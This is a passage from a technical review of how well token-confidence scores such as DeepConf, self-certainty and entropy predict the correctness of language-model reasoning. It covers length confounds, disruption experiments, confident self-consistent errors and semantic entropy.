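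With a limit of 512 responses, the 10% setting used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than majority voting over 512 responses, across three models and the four maths benchmarks. Its accuracy ranged from 0.9 points lower to 7.8 points higher. The 90% setting used 19% to 59% fewer tokens, and its accuracy was nearly the same as majority voting's.

Much of this saving comes from ending the sampling once the votes agree, which doesn't require a confidence score. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, generating 512 full responses per question took 200 million tokens. Abandoning low-confidence responses reduced this to 140 million in the 10% setting, and also stopping at 95% agreement reduced it to 66 million. In the 90% setting the figures were 194 million and 88 million, so nearly all the saving came from stopping at agreement. The majority-voting baseline didn't stop early in this way, although earlier methods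 such as Adaptive-Consistency do.

### Comparisons by other researchers

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, measured how well DeepConf's scores rank responses to the same question. They used five models and four benchmarks, three of competition maths and one of olympiad-style science problems. Their own method, prefix consistency, cuts off the last quarter of a response, has the model write a new ending and checks whether the answer stays the same. The table gives their within-question AUROCs, averaged over the four benchmarks.

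| Model | Self-certainty | DeepConf bottom 10% | DeepConf tail | Prefix consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Ministral3-14B | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

The tail score beat self-certainty on every model, but the bottom-10% score didn't beat it on any. For Ministral3-14B, all three confidence scores were below 0.5 on all four benchmarks, so its wrong responses tended to have higher confidence than its right ones, and a DeepConf filter would tend to discard right responses at a higher rate. Prefix consistency reached 0.72 for this model, so its answers did contain usable information about correctness. However, prefix consistency requires generating extra tokens, which the confidence scores don't.

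Studies that used DeepConf as a baseline for answer accuracy found small gains without a filter and larger ones with it:

- *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) proposes a vote based on how confidence changes during a response. It reports an advantage of 5.4% over majority voting, 4.8% over DeepConf with the mean score and 1.7% over DeepConf with the tail score and a 10% filter. By subtraction, DeepConf beat majority voting by about 0.6 with the mean and 3.7 with the filtered tail.
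- *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) applied DeepConf to models that operate websites. Its best version completed 43.8% of tasks on WebArena-Lite, against 43.2% for majority voting.
- Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, tested a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on grade-school maths. With eight responses, DeepConf reached 33.4% and self-certainty 32.2%. Plain voting reached 31.6% at a temperature of 1 and 41.3% at 0.6, so the sampling temperature mattered far more than the choice of voting method.

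Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the largest test of weighting without a filter. It covered eight models, five benchmarks and seven ways of weighting eight responses, including token entropy and log-probability. Weighting did not beat majority voting by a statistically significant amount in any of the 280 combinations. The weighted vote differed from the majority vote in only 1.5% of cases, and was right in 56.3% of those. This agrees with the "all responses" column in Fu and colleagues' data, but doesn't bear on the 10% column, because Althoubi didn't test DeepConf or any other filter.

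### Ranking by length did as well or better

*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) compared DeepConf's lowest-group score with a simpler score, the number of tokens in the response. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, wrote 16 responses to each of 200 competition problems from MATH500 and 300 grade-school problems from GSM8K. The ranking test excluded responses that reached the limit of 8,192 tokens without an answer, because they would have made failures too easy to spot by length.

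The length-removed figures below show whether confidence helps predict correctness beyond what length already predicts. To get them, Mallappa subtracted each question's average from the scores and from the logarithms of the lengths, then fitted one straight line to predict score from length. Mallappa computed the AUROC from only the part of the score that the line doesn't predict.

| Within-question AUROC | MATH500 | GSM8K |
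|---|---|---|
| Shorter responses ranked higher | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest group confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest group confidence, length removed (95% interval) | 0.486 (0.372 to 0.607) | 0.520 (0.463 to 0.575) |

On MATH500, ranking responses by length beat ranking them by the confidence score by 0.130 (interval 0.019 to 0.257). On GSM8K the two were about equal. Once the effect of length was removed, the confidence score was no better than chance on either benchmark, and Mallappa reports the same for mean confidence.

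Shorter windows helped on MATH500, where a moving average that mostly covers the last few hundred tokens reached 0.684. The moving average still predicted correctness less well than response length did, and it brought no improvement on GSM8K.

Early stopping gave no advantage either. Mallappa simulated it on the finished responses, using four complete responses per question to set the threshold. With half the compute needed for all 16 responses, sampling fewer responses was right 90.0% of the time on MATH500, while the best stopping rule was right 88.4% of the time. On GSM8K, the methods were within 0.6 points of one another when they used between 40% and 70% of the full compute.

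### Why the lowest window falls as a response gets longer

A longer response contains more windows, so its lowest window confidence will usually be lower even if nothing goes wrong. How much lower depends on how the confidence varies within the response.

If token confidence varied independently from one token to the next with a standard deviation of 5, the average over 2,048 tokens would have a standard deviation of 5/√2,048, or about 0.11. A response of 2,048 tokens has one window, while one of 6,144 tokens has three that don't overlap. The lowest of three normally distributed values is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, so the longer response would score only about 0.09 lower.

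But if confidence drifts slowly, staying high for a few thousand tokens and then low for a few thousand, averaging over a window doesn't cancel the variation. If the window averages have a standard deviation of 1, the longer response scores 0.85 lower, nine times as much.

Mallappa found that real token confidence drifts in this way. A power spectrum shows how much of a signal's variation is slow and how much is fast. For token confidence, power fell roughly in proportion to frequency^−0.75, so most of the variation was slow.

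To test the explanation without comparing different responses, Mallappa took responses of at least 6,144 tokens and calculated the lowest group confidence in the first 2,048 tokens, then in longer openings up to 6,144 tokens. The score fell by 0.74 on MATH500 and 0.40 on GSM8K. Adding windows can only lower a minimum or leave it unchanged, so the size of the fall is informative only in comparison with two altered versions of the same signals.

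In the first version, Mallappa shuffled the tokens of each response, which kept every confidence value but destroyed the slow drift. The fall shrank to 0.15. In the second version, Mallappa treated the signal as a sum of waves and shifted each wave by a random amount (phase randomization). This kept the drift exactly as strong but moved the highs and lows to arbitrary places, so they no longer corresponded to anything in the text. The fall was then 1.10 on MATH500 and 0.75 on GSM8K, larger than in the real signals. Slow drift is therefore enough to explain the fall, even if there are no moments at which the reasoning breaks down.

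Fu and colleagues associate words such as "Wait" with errors. Confidence dropped sharply at these words and recovered over about 50 tokens, but the drop had the same shape in correct and incorrect responses. Incorrect responses just contained these words more often, at 6.7 per thousand tokens on MATH500 compared with 5.8 in correct responses.

### What the audit leaves open

The MATH500 results are imprecise because only 31 questions had both right and wrong answers. The interval for the score with length removed reaches 0.607, so there could still be a signal about as strong as the one Zhou and colleagues measured. GSM8K had 96 such questions and an upper limit of 0.575, so any signal there is probably weak.

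Filtering also had almost no room to improve accuracy on MATH500. Majority voting was right on 92.0% of the questions, and at least one of the 16 responses was right on 92.5%, so even a perfect confidence score could have gained only one question out of 200. On GSM8K the same two figures were 91.0% and 98.0%, which left more room. Accuracy after filtering there ranged from 87.7% to 93.3%, depending on the score and on how many responses were kept, and no score improved accuracy consistently.

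Many responses were too short for the proposed mechanism to apply. Among those with an answer, 44% on MATH500 and 75% on GSM8K were shorter than 2,048 tokens. A response that short has only one window, so its lowest group confidence equals its mean confidence. Mallappa's responses averaged 3,761 tokens on MATH500 and 2,081 on GSM8K. The token counts that Fu and colleagues report for majority voting imply averages of roughly 13,000 to 29,000 on their maths benchmarks. Their responses contain many more windows, and length could affect the lowest group confidence there too, but the audit has no data on responses that long.

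Removing the effect of length also can't show why length and confidence overlap. If difficulty makes a model both write more and produce flatter distributions, then removing the effect of length also removes much of the confidence signal. The audit therefore shows that, at least for this model, the confidence score adds little for someone who already knows the length, but confidence may still be related to difficulty.

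The relation between length and accuracy differs between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's MATH500 responses into ten equal groups by length. For DeepSeek-R1, accuracy was 93.3% in the third and fourth groups and 44.4% in the longest. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, it fell from a peak of 91.1% to 24.4%. For Qwen3, accuracy hardly depended on length. (These groups mix easy and hard questions, so part of the fall reflects longer responses to harder problems.)

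DeepConf's gains follow a similar pattern. They were by far the largest for DeepSeek-8B, which also learned from R1's outputs, and much smaller for Qwen3-8B, the model DeepSeek-8B was built from. One would expect this if the filter mostly selected short responses, but five models are too few to establish that it does. Fu and colleagues compared DeepConf with majority voting but not with a filter that keeps the shortest 10% of responses. Making that comparison on their stored responses would be the most direct test.

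The tail score is evidence that length isn't the whole explanation. It always covers 2,048 tokens, so it doesn't automatically fall as a response gets longer, yet it did as well as the lowest-group score in Fu and colleagues' tests. It could still be related to length indirectly, for example if token confidence is lower at the end of long responses.

### Reconciling this with the earlier results on length

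Among correct MATH500 responses, Mallappa found a rank correlation with length of −0.50 for lowest group confidence but only −0.08 for mean confidence. Self-certainty is a mean, so the mechanism that lowers the minimum in longer responses doesn't affect it. This explains most of the apparent conflict between the audit and Kang and colleagues' plot, which showed little relation between self-certainty and length.

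On GSM8K, however, mean confidence also fell with length, with a correlation of −0.50, so averaged confidence is not always independent of length. The two studies also differ in that Kang and colleagues used the whole vocabulary, a model without long reasoning and a plot that combined different questions, whereas Mallappa used the top 20 tokens and compared responses to the same question.

Perplexity and entropy have a different length problem. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) measured how scores from Llama 3.1 8B change with length in translation, summarization and grade-school maths. Both perplexity and mean token entropy fell as responses got longer, so longer responses appeared more confident, as they did in Kang and colleagues' plot. If this also holds for models whose wrong responses are longer, both measures would tend to favour the wrong ones. That could be one reason average entropy ranked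 long reasoning responses so poorly, although nobody seems to have isolated the effect in those models.

Total log-probability has the opposite tendency, since every extra token lowers it. *UMAS* (2026), which scores the output of several models working together, tested how much of the accuracy of such scores comes from length. Length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.663, which dropped to 0.560 when only questions with outputs of similar length were compared. Under this control, every method it tested lost accuracy except perplexity, which already divides by length. But dividing by length also lowered the AUROC of the paper's own method, which suggests that the length information was helping it. Where wrong responses are longer, the total's penalty on length can help predict correctness.

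*U-Space* (2026) tested the effect of length by extending the reasoning while keeping the question and the answer fixed. The added text contained nothing that should have changed the model's certainty, yet some uncertainty estimates moved in opposite directions. The paper attributes this to differences in how the estimates combine the tokens. As with the mean and the minimum, the formula alone can determine whether a longer response looks more or less confident.

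### Length as a baseline

It is well established that longer responses from reasoning models are more often wrong. *ShorterBetter* (2025) used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as Mallappa and found that wrong responses were on average 5,541 tokens longer than right ones to the same problem. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong responses were longer in nearly all the models it tested. The difference also appeared well below the maximum length, so it doesn't come only from responses that were cut off. In *U-Space*, the median wrong response was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, but the lengths of right and wrong responses overlapped a great deal.

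Difficulty partly explains why longer responses are more often wrong, because hard questions produce both long responses and wrong answers. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that length still predicted correctness after adjusting for difficulty and for the tendency of GRPO training to lengthen wrong responses. It attributes an important part of the effect to high-entropy "forking" tokens, where the reasoning could go in several directions. If so, length and entropy partly measure the same thing, since a response with more forks is longer and contains more uncertain tokens.

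The number of words expressing doubt in a response also mostly reflects the response's length. Althoubi counted expressions such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's responses to MATH500, and the count predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.807. Once the effect of length was removed, the AUROC fell to 0.474.

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a method based on this pattern. The model generates several responses in parallel, and the software takes a vote among the first few to finish and stops the rest. With three finished responses, this beat majority voting at every level of computation tested. Like DeepConf, the method saves tokens by stopping some responses early, but it doesn't need token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

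The way researchers grade answers can make length look more useful than it is. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that AUROC is systematically biased if both the confidence score and the grader depend on length. For example, if a grader wrongly marks down long answers, any score that is higher for short answers will look better. Mallappa and Althoubi both checked final answers against a known solution, which largely avoids this problem.

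Length predicts correctness less reliably when the task changes. In Althoubi's data, its AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended maths but from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, where responses vary less in length. These figures appear to combine different questions, so they partly reflect how difficult the questions were. For all eight models, length had a lower AUROC on the other four benchmarks than on MATH500, by 0.079 to 0.220. Sequence log-probability, by contrast, predicted correctness better on the other benchmarks than on MATH500 for six of the eight models.

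## Does confidence respond to the reasoning or to fluent text?

A response can get a high confidence score because its steps follow from one another or because each sentence is predictable by itself. To find out which matters, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, broke the links between the steps of finished responses, scored the altered responses and used the scores for best-of-N selection. They expected selection to become much less accurate if the scores depended on those links. It became only slightly less accurate, and they concluded that the scores mostly measure local fluency. But accuracy fell more on maths for two of the three models, and the experiments don't rule out other explanations.

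### What each disruption removes

Suppose that the question is "A pack of 6 pens costs $4. How much do 30 pens cost?" and the model writes:

1. 30 pens make 30 / 6 = 5 packs.
2. The packs cost 5 × 4 = 20 dollars.
3. The answer is $20.

The scorer is the model that computes each token's probability, normally from the question and all the earlier text. Kim and Kim changed this context, the scorer or the text being scored.

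| Disruption | What the scorer processes |
|---|---|
| Masking | Each step with the question but no other steps, so "5 × 4" no longer follows "5 packs" |
| Query masking | Each step entirely alone, so "The answer is" could continue with any number |
| Smaller scorer | The whole response, but Qwen2.5-0.5B computes the probabilities |
| Shuffling | The same sentences in random order, such as 3, 1, 2 |
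| Paraphrasing | The same steps in the same order, each reworded separately by GPT-4o-mini |
| Truncation | Only the beginning, for example step 1 |

The disruptions affect only the scoring. Whichever response has the highest score, its original answer is the one that counts as right or wrong.

Some mistakes are contained in a single step. If step 1 says "30 / 6 = 6 packs", masking and shuffling leave the false equation intact, and the scorer may still give the incorrect result a low probability. But if step 1 is right and step 2 says "The packs cost 6 × 4 = 24 dollars", the arithmetic in step 2 is correct and only the number of packs conflicts with step 1. Masking hides that conflict, although a good scorer might still infer from the question that there should be five packs.

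Shuffling is a milder disruption than masking. A random shuffle keeps any two steps in their original order half the time, so on average half of the earlier steps that a step relies on still come before it. But order does matter to language models. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) found that training a model on responses with shuffled steps hurt its accuracy far more than training it on responses with changed content within the steps.

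### Accuracy fell by a few points at most on average

Kim and Kim tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. The benchmarks were MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond and two more multiple-choice sets, LogiQA (logic) and AR-LSAT (analytical reasoning from a law-school admission test). They sampled ten responses per question from each model at a temperature of 0.8 and split them into steps at punctuation marks. They measured confidence with self-certainty, mean log-likelihood and entropy.

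The paper's tables seem to come from two different runs. Qwen gets 36.4% on GSM8K in one and about 96% in the other. A model that solves 96% of the harder MATH-500 problems shouldn't fail most grade-school ones, so the run with the lower figure probably extracted or graded answers incorrectly. That run is also the only one with clearly labelled masking results. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over all models and benchmarks. The figures for the earlier run appear to be for self-certainty alone.

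| Disruption | Earlier run, self-certainty | Later run, self-certainty | Later run, log-likelihood | Later run, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 58.6 | 57.3 | 57.0 |
| Masking | 37.3 | – | – | – |
| Query masking | 36.6 | – | – | – |
| Smaller scorer | 35.3 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 55.9 |
| Shuffling | 38.3 | 57.3 | 56.4 | 55.5 |

Kim and Kim report an average loss of less than 1%, but most of the losses in their tables are larger, up to about 3.5 points. Selection accuracy still falls only slightly. Query masking, which hides everything except the sentence being scored, lowers it by about two points.

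An appendix table may contain the masking results for the later run. Its caption describes masked versions of the measures, but the text describes a contrastive score that Kim and Kim propose, and the figures don't match their other results for that score. If these are masking results, masking lowered accuracy to 55.4% for self-certainty and 56.6% for log-likelihood, and raised it slightly to 57.4% for entropy. Query masking lowered all three to about 55%.

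In the later run, shuffling lowered accuracy most when Llama or Phi answered maths problems. Accuracy fell in all 12 of these combinations of model, benchmark and measure, by 1.2 to 6.4 points and by 3.6 on average. The average loss in the other 33 combinations was 0.4 points.

Many of those 33 had little accuracy to lose. Qwen scored above 95% on both maths benchmarks, whichever measure was used for selection. Llama scored between 21% and 25% on GPQA-Diamond, no better than guessing among four options.

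The same problem affects paraphrasing and truncation, which Kim and Kim tested only on Qwen's MATH-500 responses. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, or one question in 500, when responses were selected by self-certainty or log-likelihood, and made no difference when they were selected by entropy. Truncation made little difference to selection by self-certainty, even when it removed most of the text, and the other two measures did slightly worse as more of the text was kept. Kim and Kim conclude that a short opening is enough to rank responses effectively. A more likely explanation is that almost any choice among Qwen's ten responses gives the right answer. On harder questions, Zhou and colleagues found no information useful for ranking in the first 1,000 tokens of Qwen3-8B's responses.

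### A small loss can be much of the gain

The accuracy of best-of-N is the accuracy of a random pick plus whatever selection adds. To find out how much of that addition survives a disruption, one needs all three figures:

share that survives = (disrupted accuracy − random accuracy) / (original accuracy − random accuracy).

Kim and Kim give the random accuracy only for Phi on GPQA-Diamond, where it is 23.9%. Self-certainty's accuracy there was 21.7% before masking and 24.2% after, so there was no initial gain over random accuracy that masking could have removed.

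For Llama on GSM8K, a rough baseline is the 82.1% accuracy that Kang and colleagues got from a random usable response. In Kim and Kim's later run, self-certainty reached 89.5% on the original responses and 85.5% on the shuffled ones. If the same baseline applied, shuffling would have cut the gain over random selection by more than half, from 7.4 points to 3.4. Kim and Kim sampled at a higher temperature, so their true baseline may be lower and the share of the gain that survived shuffling may be larger.

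Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, ran similar tests on trained reward models and did report a baseline. A reward model with 1.5 billion parameters chose among 16 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Average accuracy on four maths benchmarks was 64.4% without selection and 66.5% with it. Hiding the question from the reward model reduced the 66.5% to 66.1%. Removing the first half of each solution reduced it to 65.5%, which erased about half of the gain from selection.

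These results also show that the scores of a network trained to grade solutions depend only weakly on the question, so this weak dependence isn't unique to token probabilities. But the network did respond to contradictions. Changing the numbers in the question altered its scores more than removing the question did.

Selection accuracy can also fail to show that a score responds to coherence. Kim and Kim shuffled all ten responses to a question. If shuffling lowered every score by the same amount, the ranking would not change and the same response would be chosen, even though the score had responded strongly. A more direct test would compare each response's score with that of its own shuffled version.

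Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, make this comparison for the final answer alone. They shuffle the lines of the reasoning, discard orders too similar to the original, and measure how much the mean log-probability of the answer falls. A large fall means the answer was more predictable when the steps were in their original order. Yu and colleagues used this fall as an extra training reward for correct responses, and Gemma-3-4B reached 46.8% on five unseen sets of puzzles, compared with 41.8% when trained on correctness alone. So the probability of the answer can contain useful information about the order of the steps, even if averaging over the whole response mostly hides it.

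### Subtracting the masked score didn't help

Kim and Kim propose a score that is meant to isolate the links between steps:

contrastive score = self-certainty − α × masked self-certainty.

The masked term is supposed to measure fluency alone, so subtracting it should leave more of the contribution from earlier steps. They set α to 0.5 and use query masking. In the text, they report that this raised average accuracy from 38.72% to 39.11%, and that the contrastive score was properly sensitive to disruption. The later run doesn't support either claim:

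| Disruption | Self-certainty | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 57.9% |
| Shuffling | 57.3% | 56.9% |
| Smaller scorer | 56.2% | 56.2% |

Without disruption, the contrastive score did worse than self-certainty on all five benchmarks. If anything, it was less sensitive to the disruptions, since it lost less accuracy than self-certainty under both. Kim and Kim tried ten values of α from 0.1 to 1, and none raised any model's average accuracy by more than 0.3 points.

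One possible reason is that the masked score reflects more than fluency. If a false equation such as "30 / 6 = 6" lowers confidence within its own sentence, subtracting the masked score also removes part of the evidence of the error.

### Do wrong steps look uncertain?

Selection could still work after masking and shuffling because individual steps carry their own evidence of error. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this in competition-maths responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They used Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, to label each step as valid or invalid. Average entropy rose sharply where the reasoning first went wrong, and invalid steps had higher entropy than valid ones overall.

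However, more than 85% of these failures began in the first 30% of the response, and the model then often continued with locally coherent text that built on the mistake. Averaging entropy over the whole response therefore dilutes the brief rise. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that as two Qwen models worked through AIME 2024 problems, their token entropy fell at similar rates in correct and incorrect solutions, so falling entropy later in a solution was no sign that it was correct.

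Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, collected sets of 300 responses containing an error, from three models on maths and logic problems, and ranked the steps of each response by uncertainty. The table shows how often the first wrong step in a response was among the most uncertain 10% or 20% of its steps, averaged over the six combinations of model and task. Random ranking would give about 10% and 20%.

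| How steps were ranked | In the top 10% | In the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean negative log-likelihood | 15% | 30% |
| Mean entropy | 15% | 31% |
| Least likely token in the step | 20% | 37% |
| Highest-entropy token in the step | 19% | 36% |
| Sensitivity to small changes in the input | 39% | 54% |

Likelihood and entropy give only weak local evidence of error, and averaging them over a step weakens it further. The last row uses Wen and colleagues' proposed method, which slightly alters the numerical representation of the text in the direction that makes the response less likely, then measures how far each token's probability falls. This method found wrong steps about twice as often as the single-token measures at the 10% level, so the model has information about its errors that its ordinary next-token probabilities don't reflect well.

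In one of their examples, a harmless choice of word lowers the response's likelihood more than a mistake does. Llama had to track football players who swap positions, and it wrongly wrote that Claire was now "left" midfielder. It gave "left" a probability of 0.773 and the correct word, "right", only 0.222. Later it began a sentence with "At", which had a probability of only 0.252 because "After" and "Now" would have worked as well. "At" lowers the response's log-likelihood by 1.38 nats, while the mistake lowers it by only 0.26.

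This is good evidence that fluency and wording affect the scores, but it comes from looking at individual tokens. Kim and Kim's disruptions can't separate fluency from local evidence of error, because masking and shuffling preserve both. Only paraphrasing changes the wording while keeping the claims. Selection still worked after paraphrasing, which counts slightly against a dependence on the model's original phrasing. That result is weak evidence, though, because Qwen is so close to the maximum on MATH-500.

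### The final answer may carry some of the signal

Confidence at the final answer could also survive most of the disruptions. Masking leaves "The answer is $20" next to the question, and a capable scorer may assign $20 a higher probability than $24 from the question alone. Shuffling only moves that sentence. Query masking removes everything that could favour $20, yet in the earlier run it lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ordinary masking. This suggests that judging the answer against the question plays a limited role, but the run's apparent fault makes the figure hard to trust.

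Other studies do find that confidence is related to correctness. *TokUR* (2025), which estimates uncertainty by slightly varying the model's weights, found that uncertainty in incorrect solutions was consistently higher at or near the wrong final answer. *PiCSAR* (2026) scored responses by the joint log-likelihood of the reasoning and the answer, and found that the model's confidence in both was higher in correct responses.

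The answer can't be the whole explanation for long responses, since Zhou and colleagues found that leaving it out of the last 1,000 tokens made no real difference. It has more weight in the average of a short solution to a grade-school problem. Truncation is Kim and Kim's only disruption that can remove the answer altogether, and they didn't try it on the short responses, where it would have been most informative.

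Masking, shuffling and changing the scorer also leave the number of tokens unchanged, so any part of the signal that comes from length, as Mallappa found for DeepConf, would remain. The experiments are evidence against the idea that confidence scores work only by following the argument from step to step. Showing that the remaining signal comes from fluency would require varying fluency separately, for example by comparing the scores of several clumsy but correct solutions with those of well-written wrong ones of the same length.

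## Confident errors, hard problems and unfamiliar inputs

Wrong steps in a response tend to have slightly higher entropy and lower likelihood than right ones, and a confidence score can detect this difference. Some errors don't show it, because the model gives the wrong answer as high a probability as it would give a correct one. Confidence is also less useful on hard problems, where few or none of the sampled responses are right. A score that works on one kind of question may fail on another.

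### Why a settled error looks like a fact

Distribution A from the earlier comparison gives one token a probability of 0.97. Its entropy, its self-certainty and that token's log-probability are the same whether the token is right or wrong. A model whose training text often repeats a misconception may therefore state it as confidently as something true.

Sampling more responses does little to reveal a confident error. If the model assigns a probability of 0.97 to the wrong token, about 62 of 64 responses would give the same wrong answer, and majority voting would return it.

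The measures disagree when the model's doubt is divided between two candidates. In distribution B, for example, entropy and likelihood indicate more doubt than in A, but self-certainty indicates less. Self-certainty can therefore miss an error that the other two would flag, in addition to the confident errors that all three miss.

### How often errors are confident

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident wrong answers to questions that a model can answer. They kept only the trivia questions that the model answered correctly every time, under greedy decoding and in repeated samples, then asked them again after a short preamble. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students are taking a test, and the text contains a few deliberate mistakes. The model now answered some of the questions incorrectly.

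They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy (explained below). For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a set with equal numbers of each. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were on the confident side of the threshold.

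Training a model to follow instructions made its errors more confident. About 20% of Mistral-7B's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. Gemma-2-27B's errors were as confident as those of the smaller 9-billion-parameter version, and sometimes slightly more so.

A model tends to be confidently wrong on particular questions, so the range of 10% to 40% probably isn't just noise from an imperfect score, which always leaves some wrong answers above the threshold. Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors under the two preambles. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, using first-token probability, 27% of the questions that produced a confident error under either preamble did so under both. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by only 4%.

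These percentages are shares of the errors, not of all answers. The design also leaves out settled misconceptions, because it includes only questions the model can answer correctly. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) calls any false answer with an unusually high belief score a "delusion", and reports that such answers persist even when the model is shown evidence against them.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring settled misconceptions. For each trivia or science question, they took a model's greedy answer and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. If the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error. They tested how well several methods separated self-consistent errors from correct answers, and did the same for the other errors. The table shows each method's AUROC, averaged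 over four models and two datasets.

| Method | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Trained probe | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Trained probe plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The measure in the first row is a form of sequence likelihood. It did fairly well when the model's wrong answers varied, but for self-consistent errors its score ranged from 0.46 to 0.63, depending on the model and dataset. The probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict errors from a model's internal activations, did much better, so the activations contain information about these errors that the output probabilities mostly lack.

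Part of the fall comes from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. An answer with a probability of 0.9 comes up 15 times in a row only about 21% of the time, so the model gives most of the self-consistent errors a very high probability. The effect is stronger for semantic entropy, because the selection rule requires every sample to have the same meaning. But users face the same difficulty, because nothing in the samples distinguishes these answers from correct ones.

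Tan and colleagues studied two families of models from 2024, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. If this trend holds for newer models, confident errors will make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes.

A different model often doesn't make the same error. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Simhi and colleagues tested mean token entropy or self-certainty, so the expectation that these measures would fail in the same way is inferred from their formulas.

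### Reasoning makes wrong answers agree

Althoubi found that long reasoning makes a model's errors more alike. The test used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without written reasoning, so only the reasoning differed between the two conditions for each model. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong responses gave the same answer. Reasoning raised this chance for both models on all five benchmarks, by a median of 13 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, it rose from 38% to 51%.

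The comparison could be unfair, because a model that reasons gets fewer problems wrong, and the ones it still gets wrong may be of a different kind. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which the model made at least two errors in both modes. Reasoning still raised the chance in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

Once the reasoning has reached a result, the model writes it with high confidence, whether or not it is right. Confidence at the answer tokens may then mostly show that the reasoning has finished. Althoubi combined six signals in a formula fitted to predict correctness. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, the log-probability of the answer had a positive weight (0.129), so a more probable answer was scored as more likely to be correct. With reasoning, the weight was negative (−0.176). It was negative for all four reasoning models and positive for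 three of the four others.

The weights are not enough to support Althoubi's conclusion that higher confidence at the answer predicts an error when reasoning is on. This signal's weight in the combined formula describes what it adds once the other five signals, including agreement between responses, are known. The weight can therefore be negative even if the signal, used alone, is higher for correct answers. Zhou and colleagues found the confidence of the answer tokens informative for most of their reasoning models.

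### Doubt about wording and doubt about meaning

Token probabilities contain two kinds of uncertainty. A model may be unsure what the answer is, or it may be sure of the answer and undecided about how to phrase it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, separate the two as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the question. They used ten.
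2. Put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other, as judged by a language model or a smaller model trained for the purpose.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy over the groups.

"Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" go into one group. If the model is equally likely to give each, the entropy over wordings is log 3, or 1.10, but the semantic entropy is zero.

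Farquhar and colleagues' example of real doubt is the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for which a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C (correct) and sometimes KRAS G12D. If it gave each half the time, always in the same words, both entropies would be log 2, or 0.69. An entropy over wordings would therefore rank the harmless choice of phrase as more uncertain than the real doubt about the drug. Because the wording determines the meaning, the two quantities are related by

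entropy of wording = entropy of meaning + average entropy of wording once the meaning is fixed.

The last term is unrelated to whether the answer is correct. Mean token entropy also includes it, and sequence likelihood falls whenever the model chooses an unusual phrase. Self-certainty is less sensitive to either kind of uncertainty.

Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over wordings. That baseline uses the length-normalized probabilities of whole answers, so it differs from mean token entropy.

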